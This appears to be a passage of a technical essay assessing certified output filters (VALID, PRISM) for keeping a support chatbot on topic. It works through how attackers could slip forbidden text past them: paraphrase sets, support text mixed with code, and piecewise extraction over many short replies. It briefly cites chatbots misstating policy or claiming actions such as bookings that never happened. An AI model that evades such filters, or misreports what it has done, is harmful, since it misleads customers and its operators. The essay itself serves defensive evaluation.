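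The score also doesn't measure how often a deployed bot would answer correctly, because the system never writes an answer in this test. The base model picks a label, and VALID checks text that researchers wrote. In real use, the base model might reach the right conclusion but phrase it in a way that the guide rejects, or write a wrong explanation that looks acceptable. For the internet provider, an equivalent test would check whether the base model picks the right answer when asked if a customer can cancel, and whether VALID accepts a sentence about cancellation from the company's help pages. That test would be useful, but the provider should also have the whole system write answers and ask staff to grade them.

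The same method did much worse on MMLU-Med, a set of medical and scientific exam questions. VALID checked the correct option as if it were the bot's reply, such as "It is a cause of ophthalmoplegia" for a question about Graves' disease. The score was 37.1% at an ε of 1 and 14.1% at 10⁻¹⁰. (Emde and colleagues corrected wrong MMLU results from an earlier version of the paper.) They don't give the score without a certificate, but a looser threshold produced 65%, so the system had already lost at least 28 percentage points at an ε of 1, where the certificate excludes nothing.

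### Why the constriction ratio is not separate evidence

Emde and colleagues also report constriction ratios, the base model's probability for a string divided by the certified limit on that probability. With k set to refuse 10% of medical answers, the median ratio for off-topic answers was about 10²⁴, and 99% of the ratios were above two million. These ratios largely measure the same thing as the detection results, so they add little evidence of a separate success.

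Write r for the log ratio per token, the quantity that VALID compares with k. With one try,

log₂(constriction ratio) = N × (r − k).

VALID rejects the answer when r is greater than k, which is exactly when the right-hand side is positive. So the constriction ratio exceeds 1 if and only if VALID rejects the sample. A finding that 99% of off-topic answers have a ratio above 1 is the finding that VALID rejects 99% of them. (With more tries, the limit is T_max times higher, so an answer just over the threshold can fail the test and still have a ratio below 1.)

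The size of the ratio reflects the margin per token by which an answer failed, but it also grows exponentially with the answer's length. An answer that exceeds the threshold by 1 bit per token has a ratio of about 1,000 if it is ten tokens long and about 3 × 10³⁸ if it is 128 tokens long. Emde and colleagues found higher median ratios for Shakespeare and news than for medicine, but length alone could explain the difference, because the off-topic answers in the medical test were much shorter.

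In the Shakespeare and news tests, they also found that the ratio was highest for the off-topic strings the base model was most likely to produce, and they count this in VALID's favour. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the base model's probability is the numerator of the ratio and the certified limit doesn't depend on it. But the ratio can also understate the benefit, because it uses the base model's probability after an ordinary prompt, and an attacker's prompt could make the string far more probable.

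A large median ratio does not guarantee a useful ε either, as the MMLU-Med results show. One setting with a score of 37% had a median ratio of 10²⁰ on off-topic answers. The score was 37.1% at an ε of 1, where the domain certificate excludes nothing. Since the score changes with k, these two results must come from nearly the same setting.

At k = 5.35, the threshold that best separated medical answers from off-topic ones, VALID rejected 99% of off-topic answers and only 1% of medical ones, with a median ratio of 10¹⁹. The ratio falls as k rises, so this k should be slightly higher than the one with a ratio of 10²⁰, and its ε is probably slightly above 1. This is an estimate because the published figures are rounded, but it is consistent with Emde and colleagues' warning that a k that detects off-topic answers well may not give tight certificates.

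For answers that the base model wrote, sorting worked best at a median ratio of 10⁴⁰. Judging by the paper's table of ratios for different refusal rates, that threshold refused between 10% and 20% of good answers. The 1% figure for dataset answers is therefore a poor guide to what customers would experience.

### Two papers, two results for VALID

Zhang and colleagues reran the PubMedQA benchmark with VALID's guide and four guides of their own. The table gives the scores in percent. The base model alone scored 73.4% in the original test and 72.5% in the rerun.

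| System | Score at ε = 10⁻⁵ | Score at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, original test | 66.7 | 47.7 |
| VALID, later test | 31.8 | 0.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 65.5 | 45.1 |
| NPO | 32.3 | 14.3 |
| DPO | 28.5 | 13.2 |
| Classifier | 72.4 | 72.4 |

VALID's later score at 10⁻⁵ is less than half its score in the original test, and at 10⁻¹⁰ it is close to zero. If the original figures are right, the classifier improves on VALID but gradient ascent does not. VALID is close to unusable at a strict ε if the later figures describe what a deployer should expect.

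On LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, VALID had to refuse more than half of the good answers to get any useful ε. Zhang and colleagues found that only gradient ascent and the classifier could achieve a useful ε while refusing fewer than 20% of good answers. Gradient ascent gave the tightest certificates when refusal rates above 5% were acceptable, but only the classifier gave any useful certificate below 5%. On maths problems disguised as medical stories, VALID had to refuse about 30% of good answers before its ε dropped to 1.

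A different D_F could explain much of the disagreement. The original test used filtered SQuAD answers, but Zhang and colleagues do not specify which off-topic answers they used to set k for the benchmark, and one difficult string would be enough to force k down. They describe removing answers under ten tokens from SQuAD but mention no such rule for chatbot conversations, so if they included those conversations, short replies may be responsible. A forbidden reply of five or six tokens would affect VALID as it affected the support bot, though nothing in the paper confirms that this happened.

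The refusal rates on medical answers give this explanation some support, because for a given k they don't depend on D_F. Emde and colleagues report 1% refusals at k = 5.35, and Zhang and colleagues report 2.7% at k = 4.8. A lower threshold should refuse slightly more, so the two teams may well have used much the same guide. But at ε = 10⁻⁵ in the later benchmark, VALID accepted only 44% of the written answers to questions the base model got right, compared with 91% in the original. That result probably came from a k far below 4.8. If the models and prompts were the same, only the off-topic strings could have made k that low.

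They may not have been the same. Emde and colleagues released two versions of the medical guide, one trained on the dataset's answers and one trained further on Llama-3-8B's answers. Zhang and colleagues tested "the publicly released checkpoint" without saying which. They name Llama-3-8B as their base model, but one of their tables attributes the generated answers to its chat version, which would assign different probabilities. The small difference between 73.4% and 72.5% also suggests something in the set-up changed. It isn't clear from the two papers which of these causes matters most.

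The classifier's benchmark score of 72.4% reflects a loss of roughly one question in a thousand, but the benchmark checks answers from the dataset. In the detection tests, the classifier refused 8.6% of the answers that the base model wrote, a far higher rate. At that rate, the benchmark score would be about 66%. The classifier's ε also depends on the unpublished conversion from its scores to G(y), so an identical benchmark score at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰ may partly reflect how widely the conversion spreads the classifier's scores.

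Running one guide and one base model against both collections of off-topic answers would show how much of the gap comes from D_F. Knowing which string determined ε in each case would also help. If it was a greeting or a half-medical answer, it should be removed from D_F, but if it was a short piece of dangerous advice, the lower scores should be believed. The internet provider can check its own system the same way before it settles on k, by sorting D_F by certified limit and reading the hundred strings with the highest limits.

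## What the bound says about off-topic answers as a whole

ε limits the probability of each forbidden string separately, but a manager at the internet provider wants to know the probability that the bot produces any of them. An ε of 10⁻⁹ therefore doesn't mean that the bot goes off topic only once in a billion answers. Whether the limit on each string implies a useful limit on the total depends on how many forbidden strings there are and how improbable the guide model makes them.

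### One message in a billion wordings

The piece of medical advice mentioned earlier, with two acceptable wordings at each of 30 places, has 2³⁰ versions, or about 1.07 billion. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the base model always give this advice, picking a version at random, each version has a probability of about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the certified limit for each version is 10⁻⁹ and the system allows one try, every version passes the test, so the bot gives the advice every time without violating the certificate.

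The certificate does stop an attacker from reliably getting one chosen wording of an off-topic answer. This helps when the exact text causes the harm, as with a password or a slogan that someone wants in a screenshot. It helps less with something like a wrong drug dose, which is equally harmful in any wording.

Emde and colleagues note that the sum of the atomic limits over the whole forbidden set would bound the probability that the model gives any forbidden answer at all, but they consider this sum intractable and certify the worst single string instead.

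The two quantities can differ greatly in practice. Zhang and colleagues had the base model answer off-topic prompts and scored the answers with VALID's original guide, at a threshold they had chosen for detection. The median constriction ratio was 264 on a logarithmic scale, an enormous tightening for the typical string. But 9.5% of the off-topic answers still passed, compared with 1.5% with PRISM's classifier. These were ordinary prompts, so an attacker could do at least as well by copying the ones that worked.

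### When the limits add up to less than 1

The sum may be intractable to compute exactly, but a rough version takes one multiplication. (Neither team gives this condition.) Say that F contains about 2^(hN) strings of N tokens, so that h measures the variety of forbidden text in bits per token. If s is again the guide's average surprise, each string has a limit of T_max × 2^(−(s − k)N). The limits on all forbidden strings of that length then add up to

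T_max × 2^((h + k − s)N).

When h + k is below s, the total shrinks with every additional token, so for long enough text it gives protection against the whole group. When h + k is above s, the total grows with length and rules out nothing for long answers, however small the individual limits are.

For the support bot, k is 4 and the guide's surprise for Python is 9, so h has to be below 5. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) gives a rough idea of h. It measures how well four language models predict real English text, and it puts the remaining uncertainty below half a bit per character once a model has several thousand characters of context. One of the models averages 4.79 characters per token on web text, so half a bit per character is about 2.4 bits per token. Uncertainty is higher with less context, so h is larger for short answers. At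 one bit per character, h would be about 4.8 and the support bot would barely meet the condition. The estimate may also be off for program code, because the study used web pages, encyclopedia articles and poems.

The next table uses h = 2.4 and one try. It adds a second kind of off-topic text, laptop repair advice, which resembles broadband support. The laptop advice has a surprise of 5 bits per token under the guide, an invented figure like the others.

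| Length | Limit for one Python program | Sum for all Python programs | Limit for one laptop answer | Sum for all laptop answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 7 |
| 10 tokens | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | 16,000 |
| 100 tokens | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 10⁴² |

A limit of 8 × 10⁻³¹ on a 100-token laptop answer would look very strong in a certificate, but the limits for all such answers add up to far more than 1. The base model's surprisal for the answer is 1 bit per token, so the log ratio is 4 and the answer passes. The bot would therefore give laptop advice to anyone who asked.

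A limit on a string of N tokens supports a conclusion about the group only if it is below about 2^(−hN). With h at 2.4, that threshold is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for ten tokens and about 10⁻⁹² for 128 tokens. Emde and colleagues reported that at least 95% of their off-topic strings had limits below 10⁻¹⁰. That is low enough for a ten-token answer, but more than 80 orders of magnitude too high for the 128-token passages in the Shakespeare and news tests. Many of those passages may have had far lower limits, but the 10⁻¹⁰ figure doesn't establish that.

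The calculation is also too optimistic because it assumes every forbidden string has the average guide surprise. Suppose one Python program in a million has a guide surprise of 6 bits per token instead of 9, perhaps because it contains a lot of text about routers. At 100 tokens, each of these programs has a limit of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, but there are so many of them that their limits add up to about a million. The limits on all the other programs add up to practically nothing. The sum therefore depends almost entirely on the forbidden strings that look most like support text, and an average over D_F can barely reflect them.

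### What the base model must do for forbidden text to pass

The acceptance test leads to the same condition. Forbidden text passes only if the base model's surprise for it is at least s − k bits per token, which is the 5 bits calculated earlier for the Python program.

Five bits per token is a high level of surprise, equal to that of a random choice among 32 equally likely tokens at every step. The base model normally writes Python with a surprise of about 1 bit per token. An attacker can make the output less predictable by asking for unusual variable names or eccentric comments, but the text must still be a working program. If there are only about 2^(2.4N) working programs of N tokens, and each one that passes has a probability of at most 2^(−5N), then together they have a probability of at most 2^(−2.6N) on each try, which is the total in the table.

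When h + k is below s, an attacker needs more randomness than sensible forbidden text can contain. For laptop advice, s − k is only 1 bit, the base model's ordinary level of surprise, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything unusual.

### The copyright method behind VALID

The method that Emde and colleagues adapted already limited whole groups of answers. It comes from Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023). *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* aims to keep a model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data, and it starts from the legal test for infringement. In the United States and many other countries, a copyright owner has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the copy is substantially similar to it, so a model that produced similar text without access to the work would not infringe.

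They therefore compare the model with a "safe" model, trained without the work in question. A model is "k-near access-free" if, for every protected work and every prompt, its output distribution diverges from the safe model's by at most k bits. Their default measure is the Rényi divergence of order infinity, the same one that Emde and colleagues use. Write p for the model. The definition then leads directly to a limit on any set of outputs E:

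p(E | x) ≤ 2^k × safe(E | x).

Each string's probability under p is at most 2^k times its probability under the safe model. Because 2^k is the same for every string, we can add up the probabilities of the strings in E, and the total under p is still at most 2^k times the total under the safe model. The set E can contain every text that is substantially similar to a given novel. We don't have to count the paraphrases, because the safe model's probability for E already includes them.

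Training a separate safe model for each protected work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data into two halves and train one model on each. If a work appears only once in the data, one of the two models has never seen it and can serve as the safe model for that work. (If a work may appear in up to m training examples, they use m + 1 parts.)

One way to combine the two models is to give each output the lower of its two probabilities and then rescale so the probabilities sum to one. In one example, each model has memorised a different work and outputs it half the time, and otherwise the models agree. Each memorised work has a probability of zero under the other model, so the combination never produces either work.

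VALID derives directly from their second algorithm, CP-k. CP-k draws an output from a model trained on all the data and accepts it if the log ratio to each of the safe models is at most k, a fixed number of bits for the whole output. It keeps drawing until an output passes, however many tries that takes. If a share ν of the outputs for a prompt pass, the guarantee weakens from k bits to k + log₂(1/ν). An attacker could look for a prompt for which almost every output fails, which would make the guarantee weak and the wait long. VALID abstains after T_max tries, so the factor that repeated tries add to its bound is the same for every prompt.

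Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. To stand in for copyrighted works, they added many copies of two other pictures, which made up about 2% of the enlarged dataset. A model trained on this data reproduced both. With k at 500, CP-k rejected 3.5% of the drafts, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. They estimate that a picture of this size contains roughly 7,680 bits of information, so a safe model would produce one exact picture with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. Multiplying this by the bound's factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ still gives a limit below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. This estimate covers only exact copies. A limit for near copies would require estimating the safe model's probability of producing any picture in the whole set of near copies.

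In a second experiment, they trained pairs of language models on separate parts of a web collection and combined each pair token by token. The combined model's divergence from the safe models averaged 7% of the entropy per token for the larger pair and 13% for the smaller. If these averages held everywhere, the probability of copying a passage would fall exponentially with its length. They call this interpretation crude and acknowledge that its assumptions will not strictly hold. The reasoning resembles the comparison of k with s for the support bot, where the total allowance also grows with the length of the text.

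The safe model in Vyas and colleagues' definition receives the prompt, which makes their guarantee unsuitable for a support bot. If a user pastes in a page of a novel and asks the model to print it, the safe model will print it too, so the definition permits the copying. Vyas and colleagues find this reasonable, since nobody would blame a word processor for text that a user pastes in. But the internet provider would be blamed for a poem its bot repeated on request. VALID's guide avoids this problem because it never receives the prompt.

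*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. According to the paper, near access-freeness offers no guarantee against a user who sends many prompts, or against a single prompt built from a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. VALID's limit holds for all prompts, but like near access-freeness, it applies to each request separately.

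### What a constant threshold would guarantee

VALID could also use a constant threshold. Write κ for a fixed number of bits that replaces kN in the test. The earlier proof then gives M(y | x) ≤ T_max × 2^κ × G(y) for each string, and adding up the strings in any set E gives

M(E | x) ≤ T_max × 2^κ × G(E) for every prompt x.

This is Vyas and colleagues' result applied to a guide that ignores the prompt. G(E) is the probability that the guide, generating text on its own, produces something in E. If E is the whole forbidden set, we can answer the manager's question from the formula without estimating h or an average surprise.

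The provider could estimate G(F) by sampling thousands of answers from the guide and having people check them. A random sample is a fair test of the guide, though not of the bot, because the guide takes no prompt that an attacker could choose. If none of 10,000 sampled answers is forbidden, G(F) is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

The difficulty is that κ must be large. In the running example, the log ratio of a typical support answer is 2 bits per token, so κ must be at least 2 bits for every token in the longest answer the bot should give. The table shows what the provider would then need to keep the probability of any forbidden answer on a single try below one in a thousand.

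| Longest answer | κ | G(F) must be below | Guide samples needed, none of them forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| 10 tokens | 20 | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |
| 20 tokens | 40 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 tokens | 200 | 6 × 10⁻⁶⁴ | 5 × 10⁶³ |

Generating three million five-token answers with a small guide takes little compute, but the provider would need software to check them, and the software's mistakes would affect the result. The approach is infeasible for answers longer than about ten tokens. A constant threshold of 200 bits also lets short off-topic answers through. For example, a Python program has a log ratio of 8 bits per token, so any program of up to 25 tokens would pass.

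Emde and colleagues' growing threshold avoids this problem, at the price of the simple limit on sets. If F_N stands for the forbidden strings of N tokens, the best general statement becomes

M(F_N | x) ≤ T_max × 2^(kN) × G(F_N).

At k = 4 and 100 tokens, the factor 2^(kN) is about 10¹²⁰. The provider would have to know that the guide writes forbidden text of that length with a probability well below 10⁻¹²⁰, which sampling cannot establish. The limit for a single string is still easy to calculate, because the guide gives an exact score for any string.

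PRISM's classifier may not support any useful statement about sets of answers, because its scores are not probabilities and nobody can sample answers from it to estimate G(F).

The growing threshold can also let mixed answers through. Suppose a customer asks how to restart a router and requests a short program in the same message. The base model writes 100 tokens of support followed by 50 tokens of Python. The log ratio is 100 × 2 + 50 × 8 = 600 bits over 150 tokens, or exactly 4 per token, so the answer passes. The upper bound on the probability of that particular string is only 2⁻¹⁵⁰, but every other answer of this kind also has a tiny bound, and the bot will usually return one of them. With a constant threshold, the support text would not help the attacker, since on average it adds to the log ratio.

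On a related problem, Vyas and colleagues suggest that a ten-page output might acceptably contain 100 words from a protected work if the words are spread out, but not if they fall within a single 200-word passage. The provider could likewise apply the test to every stretch of perhaps 30 tokens as well as to the whole answer. The certificate would still hold, but the bot would refuse more good answers, since a stretch with an unusual street name might fail on its own.

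A better guide could reduce the need for a growing threshold. Even a perfect guide, one that matched the overall mix of the bot's answers, would on average give an answer a lower probability than the base model does, because it isn't given the question. The average gap would equal the information, in bits, that the answer carries about the question. If customers had a million equally common questions, that could not exceed about 20 bits, however long the answers were. A real guide's average gap would be larger, because its errors accumulate token by token. This follows from information theory, but neither team has tested whether a realistic guide could come close enough for a constant threshold to work. A guide that predicts support answers better because it is a better model of English in general might also predict off-topic text better.

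### The blocklist test

Since no one can add up the limits over F, the provider has to rely on D_F, its sample of off-topic answers. But a good result for D_F can be weak evidence about the rest of F. For example, a filter that blocks exactly the strings in D_F and returns everything else has an ε of 0 for D_F, and it refuses no good answers, assuming that D_F contains none. It would beat both VALID and PRISM on any chart of ε against refusals, even though an attacker could get an off-topic answer past it by changing a comma in a blocked string.

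A low ε for D_F is therefore useful only to the extent that D_F represents the forbidden strings outside it. Emde and colleagues trained VALID's guide using only on-topic text, so it could not have memorised D_F. If it gives low scores to thousands of off-topic strings it wasn't trained on, it will probably give low scores to other strings of the same kind.

The defence applies better to the guide than to the whole procedure. A deployer who starts from a target ε uses D_F to set k, but k is a single number, so this leaves little room for overfitting. Choices about which strings belong in D_F, such as removing answers under ten tokens, matter more.

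The same defence doesn't apply to PRISM, because its guides are trained on off-topic examples. Zhang and colleagues' separate test strings rule out simple memorisation, but many of them came from the same three sources as the training examples, and a guide could have learned to recognise the sources. The tests on LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are therefore more convincing, and on LMSYS-Chat-1M the best PRISM guides clearly beat VALID. So training a guide without off-topic text makes ε more trustworthy, but doesn't necessarily make it low.

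### From the sample to the rest of the forbidden set

If D_F is a random sample from some source, the provider can use statistics to work out how far a result for D_F carries over to new strings. The source could be, for example, the base model's answers to a large collection of off-topic prompts. The two calculations below are standard, but neither team makes them.

The first needs only that the n strings in D_F and the next string from the source are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 strings is equally likely. Each string is then equally likely to have the highest limit. The probability that the next string has a higher limit than all n strings in D_F is therefore at most 1/(n + 1). With 10,000 strings in D_F, that is about one in 10,000.

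This argument still works if the provider used D_F to set k. The provider chose the lowest of n ceilings, so the next string misses the target only if its own ceiling is even lower. The probability of that is again at most 1/(n + 1). The argument does not work if the provider trained the guide on D_F.

The second calculation uses a fresh sample, drawn after the provider fixes k and ε. If none of 1,000 new strings has a limit above ε, then with 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of strings from the source do. If the true share were 0.3%, there would be only about a 5% chance that a sample of 1,000 contained none. To lower this bound to 0.01%, the provider would need about 30,000 strings without a violation.

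These are percentages of strings, weighted by how often the source produces them, not the probability that the bot goes off topic. They also apply only to that source, so a sample in which one answer in 5,000 concerns medication provides very little evidence about drug doses.

Neither calculation covers strings that an attacker selects. If the source could produce about 2²⁴⁰ different strings of 100 tokens, all roughly equally likely, 0.3% of them would still be about 2²³² strings. An attacker doesn't draw from these at random and might ask for forbidden advice in the style of a support conversation. Such text is rare in ordinary chat data and likely to have a weak limit. A larger random sample would make the percentage more precise but wouldn't account for the attacker's choice.

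The provider can search for such strings itself. It has the guide, so it can calculate the limit for any candidate almost instantly, which an outside attacker probably can't do. Staff could write forbidden answers that sound like broadband support, keep the ones with the highest limits and vary them further. If they find a forbidden string with a limit of 0.001, then ε for the whole forbidden set is at least 0.001, even if the provider calculated a lower value from D_F. They should store these strings separately from the random sample, because adding them would break the assumption behind both calculations. If the search finds nothing above the target, forbidden strings with higher limits may still exist.

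## Where a certified support bot can still fail in use

A certificate limits how often the bot returns particular pieces of text. It doesn't account for which question the text answers, whether the text is true, what the bot wrote earlier in the conversation, or what other software does as a result. The internet provider's bot can fail in any of these ways while every certified limit holds. Most of these failures also have ordinary log ratios, so the provider needs to log the questions and answers as well as the scores, and have someone read a sample of the logs.

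### A good answer to a different question

Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot. "Once a year" is a good reply to someone who asks how often a tax report is due, but someone who asks how often to shower may get the same reply, because the guide model scores it without the question. The internet provider's bot could cause more harm. "Unplug it, wait 30 seconds and plug it back in" is standard advice for a router, but a customer might also get it after asking about a relative's oxygen machine.

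As a remedy, Emde and colleagues propose fine-tuning the base model to restate the question in its answer. For example, "You should shower once a year" contains a word that rarely comes up in tax conversations, so the guide gives it a lower score. How well this works depends on the length of the answer, because the acceptance test averages over all its tokens.

Suppose the restated words "oxygen concentrator" take three tokens, each with a surprise of 15 bits under the guide. The base model copies them from the question, so their surprise under the base model is close to zero and they add about 45 bits to the log ratio. The rest of the answer is ordinary support text, which adds 2 bits per token. With 12 such tokens, the average is 69/15 = 4.6 bits, which is above the support bot's threshold of 4, so the system rejects the answer. With 20, the average is 85/23 = 3.7 bits and the answer passes.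 The provider should therefore train the base model to restate the question in short answers, or also test each sentence separately.

The log ratio doesn't reveal this failure when the answer leaves out the subject of the question. One way to find such cases is to train a small model on past support questions, use it to score new questions, and have staff read the accepted answers to those that score lowest. Neither research team has tried this.

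### On topic and wrong

A chatbot can stay on topic and still mislead a customer, as happened in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to an Air Canada web page that ruled out claims after travel. When he claimed, the airline refused to pay.

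Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read the linked page and that the airline was not liable for what its chatbot told him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a website against another, and it ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind courts, but a provider that hopes to rely on a link or a disclaimer should take the ruling seriously. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.

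A certificate would probably not have helped. Suppose the true policy has "cannot" where the false answer has "can", and the guide gives one word eight times the probability of the other. The two answers then differ by 3 bits, or 0.15 bits per token if the answer is 20 tokens long, which is too little for any practical threshold to separate them.

The provider could put the false sentence in the forbidden set, but the guide would still score it like a normal support answer. With 20 tokens and 3 bits of surprise per token, the sentence could meet the earlier target of 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ only if k were at most 0.92. At that threshold, the bot would refuse all ten good answers in the earlier example. PRISM's classifier detected false medical answers better than VALID did, but not well enough to rely on.

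These errors appear in complaints, refund claims and corrections by human staff. The provider can find some of them sooner by extracting every price, date and deadline from the bot's answers and comparing them with the current terms. It can also prevent the base model from writing promises about money itself, by having the model only select a passage from the terms while other software inserts the exact text.

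### Short replies and long conversations

The reply "Yes." fits even more questions than "Once a year." A guide trained on support conversations gives it a high score, so the bot can return it when someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets. If the provider keeps a list of approved short replies that always pass, it should leave "Yes." and "No." off the list and train the base model to write full sentences. The guide can then reject a reply such as "Yes, you can take ibuprofen with those tablets" because its wording is off topic.

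A user can also build long content from short replies. At the earlier estimate of 2.4 bits of variety per token, a 100-token Python program contains about 240 bits. In principle, a user could extract it with about 240 yes-or-no questions, each including the program so far. Every reply could pass without breaking a certified limit.

The limits on longer fragments offer some protection, but less than the limit on the whole program suggests. Each reply in a conversation has its own limit, and for a fixed series of replies these limits multiply because the bot has to return every one. If a user splits the program into 50 replies of two tokens, the chance of getting each reply is at most about 0.001. The chance of getting all 50 in an unbroken run is at most 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, the same as the limit for the whole program.

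But a user who fails to get one piece of the program can ask for it again. The certified limit applies to each request, so after 100 attempts the chance that a given piece has appeared can be nearly 10%. If the user found prompts that reached the limits, he would need about 1,000 attempts per piece and about 51,000 in total, which would take an hour and a half at ten requests a second. He would also have to recognise the right piece when it appeared, so this method is of little use to a freeloader who doesn't have the program, but it could work for someone who wants the company's bot to produce a text he already knows.

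The copyright guarantee behind VALID doesn't protect against a user who sends many prompts either. Aloni Cohen of the University of Chicago proves this in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* with a "safe" model that ignores the prompt and outputs k random bits. A second model responds to a number with the k bits of its training data that start at that position. Any string of k bits has a probability of 2⁻ᵏ under the safe model, so the second model never diverges from it by more than the permitted k bits. A user can still recover all the training data by prompting the second model with one number after another.

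The construction also works when k is below 1. The model then returns one slightly biased bit per prompt, and the user repeats the prompt and takes the majority. With k at 0.1, the correct bit comes up about 54% of the time, so roughly 1,000 repeats are enough to identify it with 99% confidence. Ordinary training would not produce such a model, but Cohen built it to show that the definition allows it.

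Cohen also reviews experimental evidence. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked an image generator by sending the same prompt repeatedly and keeping the output closest to a target picture. This raised the probability of a copy from 0.40% to 13.64% when the prompt was the picture's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% when the prompt was designed for the attack. Cohen considers this good but not conclusive evidence against the CP-k algorithm, because the experiment accepted a fixed share of outputs, while CP-k uses a fixed threshold.

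Vyas and colleagues offer the best defence of the guarantee. They argue that a few leaked bits are unlikely to infringe because copyright protects only works with a minimum amount of content, and they cite the US Copyright Office, which does not accept names, titles or slogans for protection. Cohen himself accepts that the guarantee may be useful in many natural settings. But the argument about a few bits concerns a single output, so it doesn't answer the objection about users who combine many outputs.

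The defence is persuasive in the case of freeloaders, who have little reason to ask the support bot 240 questions to get a program that a free assistant would write at once, but it is much less persuasive in the case of medication, where a single word can do harm.

If a user tries to collect text in pieces, the logs should show a long session of very short replies, often with many abstentions between them and earlier replies pasted into later prompts. The provider can limit requests per user. It can also join the bot's replies within a session and score the combined text with the guide alone. In the running example, support text averages 3 bits of surprise per token under the guide and Python averages 9, however improbable each piece was under the base model. The provider would first have to measure ordinary sessions for comparison. Scoring the combined text would still miss a series of "Yes"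 and "No" replies, which is another reason to have the bot answer in full sentences.

An attacker could also try to make the base model copy text from the prompt that raises the guide's score, as described earlier, though Emde and colleagues think this would be hard to exploit.

### When the bot can act

Besides writing to customers, many support bots can book an engineer, credit an account or cancel a contract. The base model does this by writing a tool call, a line of text that other software reads and carries out.

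VALID tests an answer only once it is complete. If the software carries out tool calls while the base model is still writing, it may cancel a contract for a draft that then fails the test. With five tries, the system could credit an account five times and then abstain. The software should therefore hold any call that changes something until the draft has passed. It can't always hold lookups, since the base model may need an account balance before it can write the answer, but repeating a lookup does little harm.

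The provider could add tool calls to the guide's training data and run the acceptance test on each call. The resulting limit would apply to exact calls, but it would do little to prevent harmful ones, because a command to cancel the wrong customer's contract has the same form as a command to cancel the right one. The guide doesn't receive the conversation, so any eight-digit account number has about 27 bits of surprise. In a ten-token call, the number alone adds 2.7 bits per token to the log ratio, so correct calls may fail as often as incorrect ones.

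Conventional software is better suited to checking that the account belongs to the logged-in customer, that a credit is below a set amount, and that the customer has confirmed a cancellation.

The bot can also claim to have done something it hasn't, like the bot in KIRO 7's report that invented a case number. "I've booked an engineer for Tuesday" is an ordinary support sentence, so it passes the test whether or not a booking exists. The provider can find these cases by comparing the bot's claims with the booking records every day. It can prevent them by having the booking system write the confirmation from fixed text after storing the booking.

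### What to measure again after a change

The formula for the certified limits doesn't include the base model, so the provider can replace that model without changing the limits. Zhang and colleagues list this as one of VALID's advantages. But the system must test the probabilities that the new model actually samples from. If the new model splits text into different tokens, the provider should also keep measuring length in the guide's tokens.

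| Change | Certified limits | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| New base model, system prompt or help pages | Unchanged | False rejections, and how often off-topic drafts pass |
| New guide model | All change | Limits on D_F, the choice of k, false rejections |
| New k or number of tries | Change by a known factor | ε, false rejections |
| New D_F | Unchanged for each string, but ε may change | ε, and k if ε misses the target |
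| New product, price or language, with the same system | Unchanged | False rejections on the new answers, and ε after adding matching off-topic text to D_F |

A new base model can make the bot refuse many more good answers even though the limits stay the same. If the guide learned from the old model's answers, it may fit a new model with a different style less well. Refusals can also rise if the new model is more confident. If it writes the same support answers with half a bit less surprise per token, every log ratio rises by half a bit. For the ten support answers in the earlier example, with k at 2.08, refusals would go from four to eight.

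If the provider rents its base model, the vendor may update the model without much notice. The provider should therefore regularly rerun a fixed set of support questions, even if it has changed nothing itself.

A new guide takes more work, because a threshold k that suits one guide may not suit another. Zhang and colleagues chose k using 1,000 on-topic and 1,000 off-topic answers kept separate from the training and test data. Whenever the provider retrains the guide, it needs a set like this and has to recalculate ε.

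New products are the most likely reason to retrain. If a new router's name takes three tokens, each with a surprise of 15 bits, it affects the log ratio exactly as "oxygen concentrator" did. The bot would refuse short answers about the router when customers start asking about it.

Replacing the new router's name with an old one's before the guide scores an answer may fix the problem with less work than retraining, though neither team has tested this. The proof would still hold because the score would still depend only on the answer. The provider would have to recalculate the limits for any forbidden strings that contain the new name, since their scores would rise too.

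Price changes can make the bot's answers less accurate as well as less frequent. Suppose the cancellation fee has changed, and the base model gives the new fee in 80% of its drafts and the old one in 20%. If the guide was trained on old conversations, it may give the new fee such a low probability that half the correct drafts fail the test, while all the drafts with the old fee pass. Then 40% of all drafts would pass with the new fee and 20% with the old one, so a third of the customers who got an answer would get the wrong fee, compared with a fifth without the test. Extra tries would reduce abstentions but leave that proportion unchanged, so more customers would get a wrong answer.

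A guide trained only on English gives low scores to Polish support answers, so Polish-speaking customers would mostly get abstentions. Training the guide on Polish is likely to raise the limits on Polish text in general, including text unrelated to broadband. D_F therefore needs to include off-topic Polish text, or ε will provide no evidence about it. Tokenizers also often split Polish words into more pieces than English ones, and the later pieces of a word are easy to predict, which lowers the average surprise per token. The provider may therefore need a separate threshold for each language. The proof still holds with separate thresholds as long as the software determines the language from the answer, not the prompt.

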